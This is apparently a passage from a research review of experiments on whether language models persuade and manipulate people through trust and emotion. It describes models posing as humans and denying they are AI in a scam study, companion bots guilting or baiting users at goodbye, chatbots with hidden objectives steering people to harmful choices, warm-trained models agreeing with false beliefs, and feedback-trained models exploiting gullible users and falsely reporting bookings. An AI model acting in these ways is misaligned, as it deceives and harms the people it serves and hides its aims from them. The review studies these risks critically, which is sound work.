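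Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the title. Among the human replies that had changed someone's mind, trust was the second rarest of the nine labels. Those replies shared knowledge and pointed to similarities with the poster more than other human replies did.

Crowdworkers who compared the two kinds of reply thought the model's was more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases. But they were guessing about posters who never saw the models' replies, so the 83% may reflect what readers find agreeable. The replies also differed in more than their expressions of understanding, including in how many social functions each one combined. A better experiment would delete "I understand your perspective" from half of a model's replies and measure whether those replies changed their readers' own minds less.

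### Reading the other person

A persuader might also succeed by using theory of mind to work out what the other person believes and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested this with a game called MindGames in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). A persuader and a target discuss three proposals. If the proposals are about AI policy, for example, each may raise or lower the speed of development, safety and public trust. The persuader wants proposal A and knows all the facts about the three proposals, while the target is missing four of those facts.

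Suppose the target gives a proposal one point for each of these things that it raises and takes one away for each that it lowers. The missing facts are that A raises speed, that C lowers safety, and that B raises both speed and trust. With invented scores for the rest, the game might look like this:

| Proposal | Score at first | After learning about A and C | After learning all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
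| A | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| C | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C and would choose B if it knew everything. The persuader cannot lie, and it wins only by revealing the facts about A and C while withholding those about B. In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the other it has to ask.

In the first study, 124 people and OpenAI's o1-preview tried to persuade a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. When they had to ask about the program's knowledge and values, people won 29% of games, and o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10% that the researchers allowed for luck. When they were shown that information, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. The model could plan well once it had the facts about the program, but it was bad at getting them.

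Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model. They then replaced the program with people, who first played a role with assigned values and later acted on their own:

| Target | People, had to ask | o3, had to ask | People, could see | o3, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
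| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even in games meant to require asking the target questions. It rarely asked any. With the role-players, it averaged 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per game. The same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. So o3 persuaded people without using the skill that the game was designed to test.

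The persuader didn't simply trick the role-players, since their choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been. Many people said what they wanted without being asked, and some may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals suited them equally well. People acting on their own values could also change their minds about what mattered, which the program couldn't do.

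The evidence on human targets is thin. The researchers had to exclude more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or reported values. The 94% win rate comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17, and its lead over people in the games where it had to ask is not statistically significant. o3's failure against the program may also be partly due to poor planning or a strangely unhelpful partner.

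Still, o3 did much better with people's own values when it could see them (94% against 43%), although that difference weakens when the researchers relax their exclusions. This seems at odds with the tiny effect of personalisation in the 2025 experiments. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that MindGames is designed so that the right thing to say depends on the target's values, whereas much the same arguments about real policies may work on most people. The game is also about knowledge and preferences, so a model could be good at it and still fail to notice that someone is upset.

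### Do models with higher emotional scores persuade better?

To test whether emotional skill makes models persuasive, researchers could give many models an emotional intelligence test and a persuasion task, then correlate the scores. The large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do not report this correlation. A high correlation would be hard to interpret because general capability could raise both scores. Among open models with the same conversational training, persuasion rose by 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. EQ-Bench's correlation of .97 with a test of general knowledge suggests that scores on fixed-answer emotional tests also rise with general capability.

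Suppose persuasiveness correlates .70 with general capability. Emotional scores would then correlate with persuasiveness at about

.97 × .70 = .68

even if understanding emotions contributed nothing to persuasion.

Comparing the companies' leading models would partly avoid this problem, because Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of size among them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of these models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Emotional skill may not explain that gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 had almost the same rating in English (1079 and 1089) in FACET, the benchmark of replies to people in distress. Other versions of Claude and Grok may differ more, and seven models are too few to separate emotional skill from everything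 else that varies between companies.

Zhu and colleagues' two versions of Qwen3-8B would make a cleaner comparison, since one had extra training in emotional dialogue and the two are otherwise nearly equal in ability. Researchers could have both argue for the same policies to test whether the training affects how persuasive the model is.

### Signing, giving and deciding

Most of these results concern political opinions, and getting people to act is different. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, which participants could then sign with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average. The models used one of eight strategies:

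| Strategy | Increase in signing, in points |
|---|---|
| A free mixture of all the others | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Four others, including emotional appeals and anticipated regret | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue came last, though they were among the best ways to change opinions. The emotional appeals, which used vivid images, empathy and outrage at injustice, did better than the facts, but no strategy was far ahead of the rest. Models given the mixture could choose whichever methods seemed to suit the person, which might take some emotional skill, but they beat the best single strategy by only 2.5 points.

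Across the eight strategies, the effect on support for the petition correlated only .18 with the effect on signing. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of opinion are a poor guide to behaviour. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because with eight strategies the true figure could be anywhere from about −.6 to .8. The poor results from using facts are more convincing. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, and who probably needed encouragement more than arguments.

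The last of the debater experiments, which measured donations, suggests something similar. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, so its strategy again relied on information, though of a more practical kind.

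Participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and better at stirring their emotions. They also rated it higher on everything else the researchers asked about, so the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The widest gap was in helping people form a concrete plan to give. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either Claude or the canvassers.

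Conversations with chatbots shifted people's opinions of candidates but seldom changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Supporters of Kamala Harris who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on average, and Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards her.

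Signing a petition or donating a pound asks little of a person. Someone deciding whether to leave a husband or move a dying parent into a hospice has fewer statistics to weigh, and their own feelings are a large part of the evidence. A persuader who could read and shape those feelings would have much more opportunity to influence them than in an argument about rail fares. Purchases may fall in between, since people buy pensions and perfume for different reasons. The experiments on policies and petitions provide little evidence about any of these decisions, so they can't rule out that emotional skill matters a great deal there.

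### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss the topic at issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

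The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the changes were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Persuasion can be strong even when it is hidden. The models in the petition experiments were also told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and they raised signing by nearly 20 points in conversations of about seven minutes. Those conversations were entirely about the petition, whereas the covert chatbot could only persuade people when they brought up economic policy, which most people probably don't do very often with a chatbot. A chatbot that raised the subject itself, or slanted its advice on something people ask about every day, might have a larger effect.

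The researchers also didn't test whether the chatbot could use people's affection or loneliness to change their minds. It argued against their views when it had the chance. Eight weeks may be long enough for some users to become attached to a chatbot, but that attachment is unlikely to affect their views on economic policy.

The result makes accidental influence on political opinions look less worrying. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests this, since models shifted people's opinions when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversations. The result also fits Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI's success in experiments has yet to show up in real campaigns. A campaign must first get people to sit through a conversation. But the companies that run popular chatbots already reach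 hundreds of millions of people a week in conversation, and even a one-point shift could decide a close referendum.

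## Can language models manipulate people through trust and emotion?

In experiments, language models have won strangers' trust by posing as human, kept people talking after they said goodbye, and steered them towards choices that were bad for them. These experiments show that models can influence people through trust and emotion. But none of the main ones compared a more emotionally skilled model with a less skilled one, so they don't show how much that skill matters.

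### A week of texting with a stranger

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then talks them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a model could befriend people this way. Participants, mostly from a university community, texted each of two strangers on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed both were people, but one was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both strangers kept the conversation platonic and tried to build trust, and on the seventh day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

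Of the 22 people who finished the week, ten (46%) installed the model's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the model and a stronger sense of connection with it. They rated it as somewhat more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The human partners in the study were recruited from a university, had six hours of training, and did the texting as part of their regular work. Real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence, so Gressel and colleagues expect that they would do better than the recruits. The press covered the study in summer 2026, in stories such as WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) wrongly described the human partners as scammers.

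The difference between ten people installing the model's app and four installing the human's is also small. Everyone received both requests, so only those who agreed to exactly one provide evidence of a difference. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, six people complied only with the model and none only with the human. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If none of the four installed the model's app, the split would be ten to four, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The apps also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool. The trust ratings are firmer evidence, with a p-value of .007 for the overall score.

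Participants' comments suggest that the model's warmth contributed to its success. One called the model "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". But the model may have done well simply because it was livelier to talk to, since participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Researchers could test whether emotional skill mattered by comparing two versions that text equally often, one attentive to feelings and the other merely chatty.

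The model's success also depended on a lie. Some participants suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them ended up believing its denials. When the researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same human persona and asked them outright whether they were AIs, none admitted it in 100 attempts each. (These were 2025 models.)

Warmth makes this kind of scam hard to detect, too. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' safety filters, programs that scan messages for harmful content, on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of them, but always because of an innocent remark, such as a friendly joke it classed as harassment. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of conversations in which a scammer demanded unpaid tax, because those contain threats. It correctly flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because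 messages such as a question about someone's day are harmless by themselves.

The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. In one operation, about 87% of the workers made first contact with targets and befriended them, which is the work a model could most easily take over. Managers kept the last stage, getting the money, for senior staff because it takes improvisation and a close reading of emotional cues. If the managers are right, emotional skill matters most at the stage that the experiment could only imitate, since installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

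### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user on six apps, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies.

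On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and had no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companies design their apps this way to keep users. Companies do have that incentive, but some of the clinginess may come from how the characters are written. Several of the apps let users create their own characters, and one written as a jealous lover will probably object when someone leaves. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies.

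To measure the effect on real people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange, imagined being the user and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app or criticise it to others.

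| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Would quit the app (0–100) | Would criticise it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints that it has something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
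| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The increase of "up to 14×" reported in the abstract is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

That reply kept people talking by making them curious, and the appeals to guilt and need had much less effect. Participants who stayed longer did not report enjoying the conversation more, and guilt did not explain why they stayed. Some replied angrily. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were replying out of politeness.

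Claiming to need the user gained the least time and caused nearly the most resentment. Hinting at something more gained the most time and caused no more resentment than a neutral goodbye. People did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they seem to have noticed the manipulation without minding it much. But they gave these ratings right after reading about an imaginary app, so the ratings don't show whether real users grow resentful over time or delete the app.

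The experiment varied the emotional content of one message, not the chatbot's skill. Everyone in a group got the same sentence, whatever their mood, so the chatbot did not need to understand anyone's feelings. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The length of contact may matter more for guilt, which usually requires a relationship. People who have talked to the same companion every night for a year might find "I need you" much harder to ignore than people who met it fifteen minutes ago.

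### Hidden objectives

A chatbot can also use a person's trust to change their decision. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary problems each. Some people had to choose a product or a shop, and others had to decide how to handle a difficulty such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had four possible solutions, one good and three harmful in different ways. A harmful purchase might come with hidden fees, and a harmful response to the quarrel might be to blame oneself for everything.

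Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The assistant was one of three kinds. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden objective of steering the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
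|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The list of strategies made almost no difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, and that manipulation therefore takes no special expertise.

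That goes too far, because the researchers had instructed both manipulative assistants, including the one without the list, to work out the user's beliefs, intentions and emotions before replying, and to consider the weaknesses that went with the user's personality. The results show that a list of textbook techniques adds little to a model that is already doing this, but not what a model with a hidden objective would achieve if it ignored the user's feelings. Adding such a version would have been simple and would have directly tested the contribution of emotional reasoning.

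In this study, decisions about money and about emotional problems look about equally open to manipulation. The researchers also conclude that people are easier to manipulate about money, because more of them switched to harmful purchases, but more people did so with the neutral assistant too. The hidden objective raised harmful switches above the neutral assistant's level by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, which make that increase 27 points.

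People were less suspicious in the emotional conversations. When the assistant had the list of strategies, 29% of the participants choosing products mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 10% of those discussing emotional problems. People are more likely to expect an ulterior motive from a seller than from someone helping them make up with a friend. The manipulation in the emotional scenarios was also mostly pleasant. The assistant tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its replies and used guilt in only 5%.

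The participants considered scenarios written by the researchers rather than their own problems, and the study excluded anyone with a mental or physical health condition, for good ethical reasons. Real feelings about a problem might make people more stubborn or more suggestible, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Predicting who will change their mind

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can predict from a transcript what will influence someone, or which conversations have done harm. The first ability would be useful to a manipulator and the second to a safety team. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talked with GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related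 statement, for example that AI can provide emotional support.

The chatbot had a hidden objective in four of the six conditions. In two of these the objective was harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, and in the other two it was meant to benefit the user. In half of the conditions, the chatbot also had a profile of the participant, including their personality and values. Shen and colleagues report that people were "twice as likely" to move towards the harmful belief when the objective was harmful. This is based on an odds ratio of 2.01, which is a somewhat smaller effect than doubling the likelihood. If 30% of people would have moved that way otherwise, doubling the odds raises the share to 46%, about one and a half times as many.

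The researchers then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to how much people's beliefs had changed, and the correlation was weak (.14). The scores for deception and manipulative tactics were not related to belief change. A chatbot can use a manipulative tactic that fails, or change someone's mind without using any tactic that a detector recognises.

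Asking models directly to predict a person's final rating worked better. Four models' predictions of the change correlated between .38 and .46 with the actual change, which Shen and colleagues call moderate. But GPT-4o, the best of the four, was still off by 14.3 points on average. Beliefs changed by an average of 15.7 points, so predicting no change for anyone would have been hardly worse. The models also knew each person's first rating, which is itself informative because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. It would be useful to know how well the first rating alone predicts the change.

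Giving the models a profile of the participant barely improved their predictions. GPT-4o's correlation fell from .460 to .453, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably, from .38 to .42. Personalisation also had a small effect in experiments on political persuasion. A model that can't predict how a particular person will react has little basis for tailoring its manipulation, however well it answers questions about Alfonso's feelings. But a demographic profile is a crude guide to what someone feels, and a companion that remembers a year of conversations would have far more information about the person.

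### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest study of manipulation, testing Gemini 3 Pro on 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. In each country, they ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health. They always gave the model a hidden goal and sometimes also told it to use manipulative tactics. The comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

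The researchers recorded whether people became surer of a view they already leaned towards, whether they changed sides and whether they acted on their views. The actions involved small amounts of money that participants believed was real. They could donate part of a bonus to a campaign, invest it or give it up for a trial of a food supplement.

| Subject | Decision | Model told to use manipulative tactics, compared with cards | Model with only a hidden goal, compared with cards |
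|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | More people became surer, changed sides and were willing to sign a petition | The same |
| Finance | Divide a sum between a safe and a risky fund | More people became surer, changed sides and invested their bonus | The same, though fewer became surer than with manipulative tactics |
| Health | Choose between two supplements | More people changed sides | Fewer people became surer |

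The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Both the funds and the supplements were fictitious, so ignorance of the subject can't explain the difference. Participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The cards were also more persuasive on health because they showed what looked like reviews by other users. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, talking to the model may have helped people engage with the details. If so, the model influenced people partly by teaching them, though in a biased way.

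The results on public policy provide the best test of whether manipulative tactics work, because the researchers counted the tactics only there. A model judge checked the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in people's beliefs or actions between the two conditions.

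Some tactics were related to the outcome. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model urged in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when the model disparaged other groups or raised doubts about the world around them. Emotional pressure may backfire, and the clingy goodbyes on companion apps also caused resentment. But the model may also have used fear and guilt more with people who were already resisting. The researchers did not correct for the number of relationships they tested, so some of these could be due to chance.

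Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries. For example, Indian participants were more willing to act in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them became surer of their views. A company that tests a chatbot only on Americans therefore can't assume the results hold elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues say others should study subjects including mental health, companionship and romance. Reading someone's emotions would probably help a manipulator most in these subjects, whereas an experiment on fictitious investment funds gives a model few feelings to exploit.

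### Persuading a simulated person

Recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have models try to persuade other models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested ten models this way. The models tried to shift another model's opinion in one task and to change its vote in the other.

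The models shifted opinions in the intended direction in 82% to 99% of attempts and manipulated votes in 65% to 94%, far higher success rates than any seen with people. Liu and colleagues conclude that recent models are much more persuasive than earlier ones and pose critical risks.

The researchers attribute the high success rates to a "compliance-obedience bias" in the models being persuaded, which developers have trained to please the people they talk to. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to resist persuasion as people do, the average shift in its opinions fell by about 60% with the same persuaders. The high rates are therefore less alarming, because they depend heavily on how easily the target is persuaded.

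The models also rank differently on the two tasks. Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate at shifting opinions and the highest at manipulating votes. Across the ten models, the two rates correlate at only .14. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation would probably be much higher if both tasks measured a general ability to manipulate.

An earlier edition of the same report found that more capable models were clearly more persuasive when tested on people. But with simulated targets, GPT-5.2 had the smallest average effect on opinions and the lowest success rate with votes, though it was among the most capable of the ten models. Perhaps safeguards limited it, or perhaps what persuades a model differs from what persuades a person.

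Simulated people can be too stubborn as well as too gullible. In the MindGames experiments, o3 did far better against people than against a rule-following program when it had to ask about its target's views. Simulation can also change the persuader's behavior. Akbulut and colleagues' model used manipulative tactics more often in artificially generated conversations than with real participants. Tests with simulated targets are useful for finding out which tactics a model might use, but they are a poor guide to whether it would succeed with people.

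### Thresholds and law

Developers and lawmakers have begun to set limits on manipulation. Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, has included a threshold for harmful manipulation since September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The company assessed Gemini 3 Pro using early results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

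It is hard to tell from such experiments whether a model has reached such a threshold. Researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they measure whether people give up part of a £3 bonus. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals could still add up to serious harm across a society. That is plausible, but it means the verdict on a model depends on a judgment about how far small effects add up, as well as on the data.

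The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques where significant harm is likely, and the ban covers text as well as speech and images. A chatbot that talked people out of their savings would easily meet the harm condition, though the criminals behind it would already be breaking other laws. A companion app that delays a goodbye by 80 seconds probably would not, unless the delays added up to a more serious harm, such as chronic sleep loss in a teenager. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities under the same harm condition, but it names only age, disability and social or economic situation, and not loneliness, which a companion app could exploit most easily.

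The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions or tone of voice. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, inferring emotions from the way someone types counts as emotion recognition, but inferring them from the content of a written text does not. Every experiment described here used text, so none of the chatbots would have counted as an emotion recognition system.

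Neither the Act nor Google DeepMind's threshold refers to emotional intelligence scores. A regulator would currently have little basis for using them, because none of these experiments measured whether models with higher scores manipulate people more successfully.

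## Does training a model in emotional skill make it more likely to manipulate?

There is no good evidence that teaching a model to understand emotions makes it more manipulative, largely because none of the main experiments has tested this directly. Researchers have instead studied two kinds of training that are easy to confuse with it. Training a model to sound warm makes it agree more often with users' mistakes, and rewarding a model for users' approval can teach it to exploit the most gullible users.

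### Three routes to harm

Training in emotional skill could make a model better at manipulating people, for example by teaching it to notice which fear will sway a particular person. It could also make the model more inclined to manipulate, or make people trust the model more, so that its bad advice does more damage.

To test whether emotional training makes a model better at manipulation, researchers would tell versions with and without the training to manipulate people, then compare the results. Google DeepMind's study gave such instructions to only one model. Testing the skills that manipulation seems to need is easier. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima (2025) argues that assessments of deception should include theory of mind, and found that theory of mind had improved less than reading comprehension across a series of open models. But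 such a test can't show how well a model would manipulate people. In the MindGames experiments, o3 persuaded people while hardly using the skill that the game was designed to test.

Researchers could test for a change in inclination by running Google DeepMind's propensity test on both versions of the model, giving each a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Training can change a model's inclinations. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models (training them further on a small set of examples) to show dark-triad traits raised their rate of deceptive lies from 34% to about 48%. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), researchers instead strengthened activity patterns associated with those traits inside a model. The model became no more willing to hide a car's defect from a buyer, but it became more willing to report a colleague's error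 for personal advantage, a change that a study counting only lies would have missed.

To establish whether warmth affects trust, researchers would give people the same bad advice in warm or neutral wording and compare how many followed each version.

### Training for warmth

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions also included a remark about the user's feelings, a wrong answer that the user believed, or both.

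| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the article's example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The warm models made 11 points more errors when users stated a false belief and about 7 points more when there was no belief to agree with, so sycophancy explains only part of the increase, roughly 4 points. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases for the four sets of questions, with nothing added to the questions, were between 4.9 and 8.6.

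Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only lowered the 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, apart from a drop in Llama 8B's general knowledge, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. In the most useful check, the researchers trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning on these conversations did not in itself cause the extra errors. Telling models to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

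In Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the instructions for rewriting the replies were to use reassurance, validation of feelings and the word "we", with a final reminder to "transform only the style". Nothing in the training rewarded a correct judgement of what someone felt, and none of the tests measured one. A model that comforts a sad person by agreeing that the Earth is flat may therefore understand sadness no better than before. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn to agree with false claims from human writing, in which warm people often avoid contradicting each other, or from human raters who reward warmth over correctness.

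Agreeing with a user's mistake also differs from manipulation, because the model isn't steering the user towards anything. Agreeing can still do harm, for example when someone wants to hear that their chest pain is nothing and the model tells them so.

### Warmth or retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the main culprit is the retraining, whatever its tone. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three small models on three versions of it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies and another made them all warm. The third, "adaptive" version used a warm tone for emotional messages, a firm one for mistaken users and a direct one for factual questions. These are the averages over the three models:

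| Replies used in training | Factual questions correct | Honest under pressure | Resisted the user's opinion | Counselling replies (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 66% | 50% | 4.8% | 3.7 |
| Original | 59% | 46% | 3.5% | 3.2 |
| Warm | 60% | 55% | 3.7% | 4.3 |
| Adaptive | 60% | 70% | 4.5% | 3.3 |

The original replies lowered factual scores as much as the warm ones did. That supports Shi and colleagues but is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which trained on conversations from the same source and got no worse. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues used about ten times as much data, which may have made the models forget more and hidden the effect of tone. They also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, where tone has little chance to affect the answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the models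 answer in their own words. Shi and colleagues' models already agreed with users' opinions more than 95% of the time before any fine-tuning, so their sycophancy could hardly increase.

Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that misplaced warmth can make a model less honest. The warm version of each model scored lower than the adaptive version on the honesty test, which includes requests such as writing an article to prove that the Moon landings were a hoax. The same happened in a second experiment with different training data. Probably both explanations are partly right, and the size of each effect depends on the model and the data.

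### Rewarding approval

Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for pleasing users in their paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama 3 8B talk to simulated users who gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, and they repeatedly retrained it on the results. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. Others wanted a ticket the booking system failed to provide, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

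At first, all the users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users approve of harmful encouragement. These users' background information implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Some invented numbers show why so small a minority matters. Suppose ordinary users approve of sensible advice 90% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, and gullible users do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sensible advice wins approval in

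.98 × .90 + .02 × .10 = 88.4%

of conversations. A model that encourages everyone gets 11.6%, and one that treats the two groups differently gets 90%. The gain over sensible advice is only 1.6 points, but a model can obtain it only by recognising the gullible users.

Emotional understanding may become dangerous here, because the reward gives the model an incentive to exploit people and reading them well helps it identify whom to exploit. Emotional skill may similarly make people who already mean harm more effective. A model that couldn't recognise dependence would earn the most approval by treating everyone properly. Williams and colleagues made recognition easy by letting the model read the user's background, but the targeting also appeared when that text did not describe anyone as gullible.

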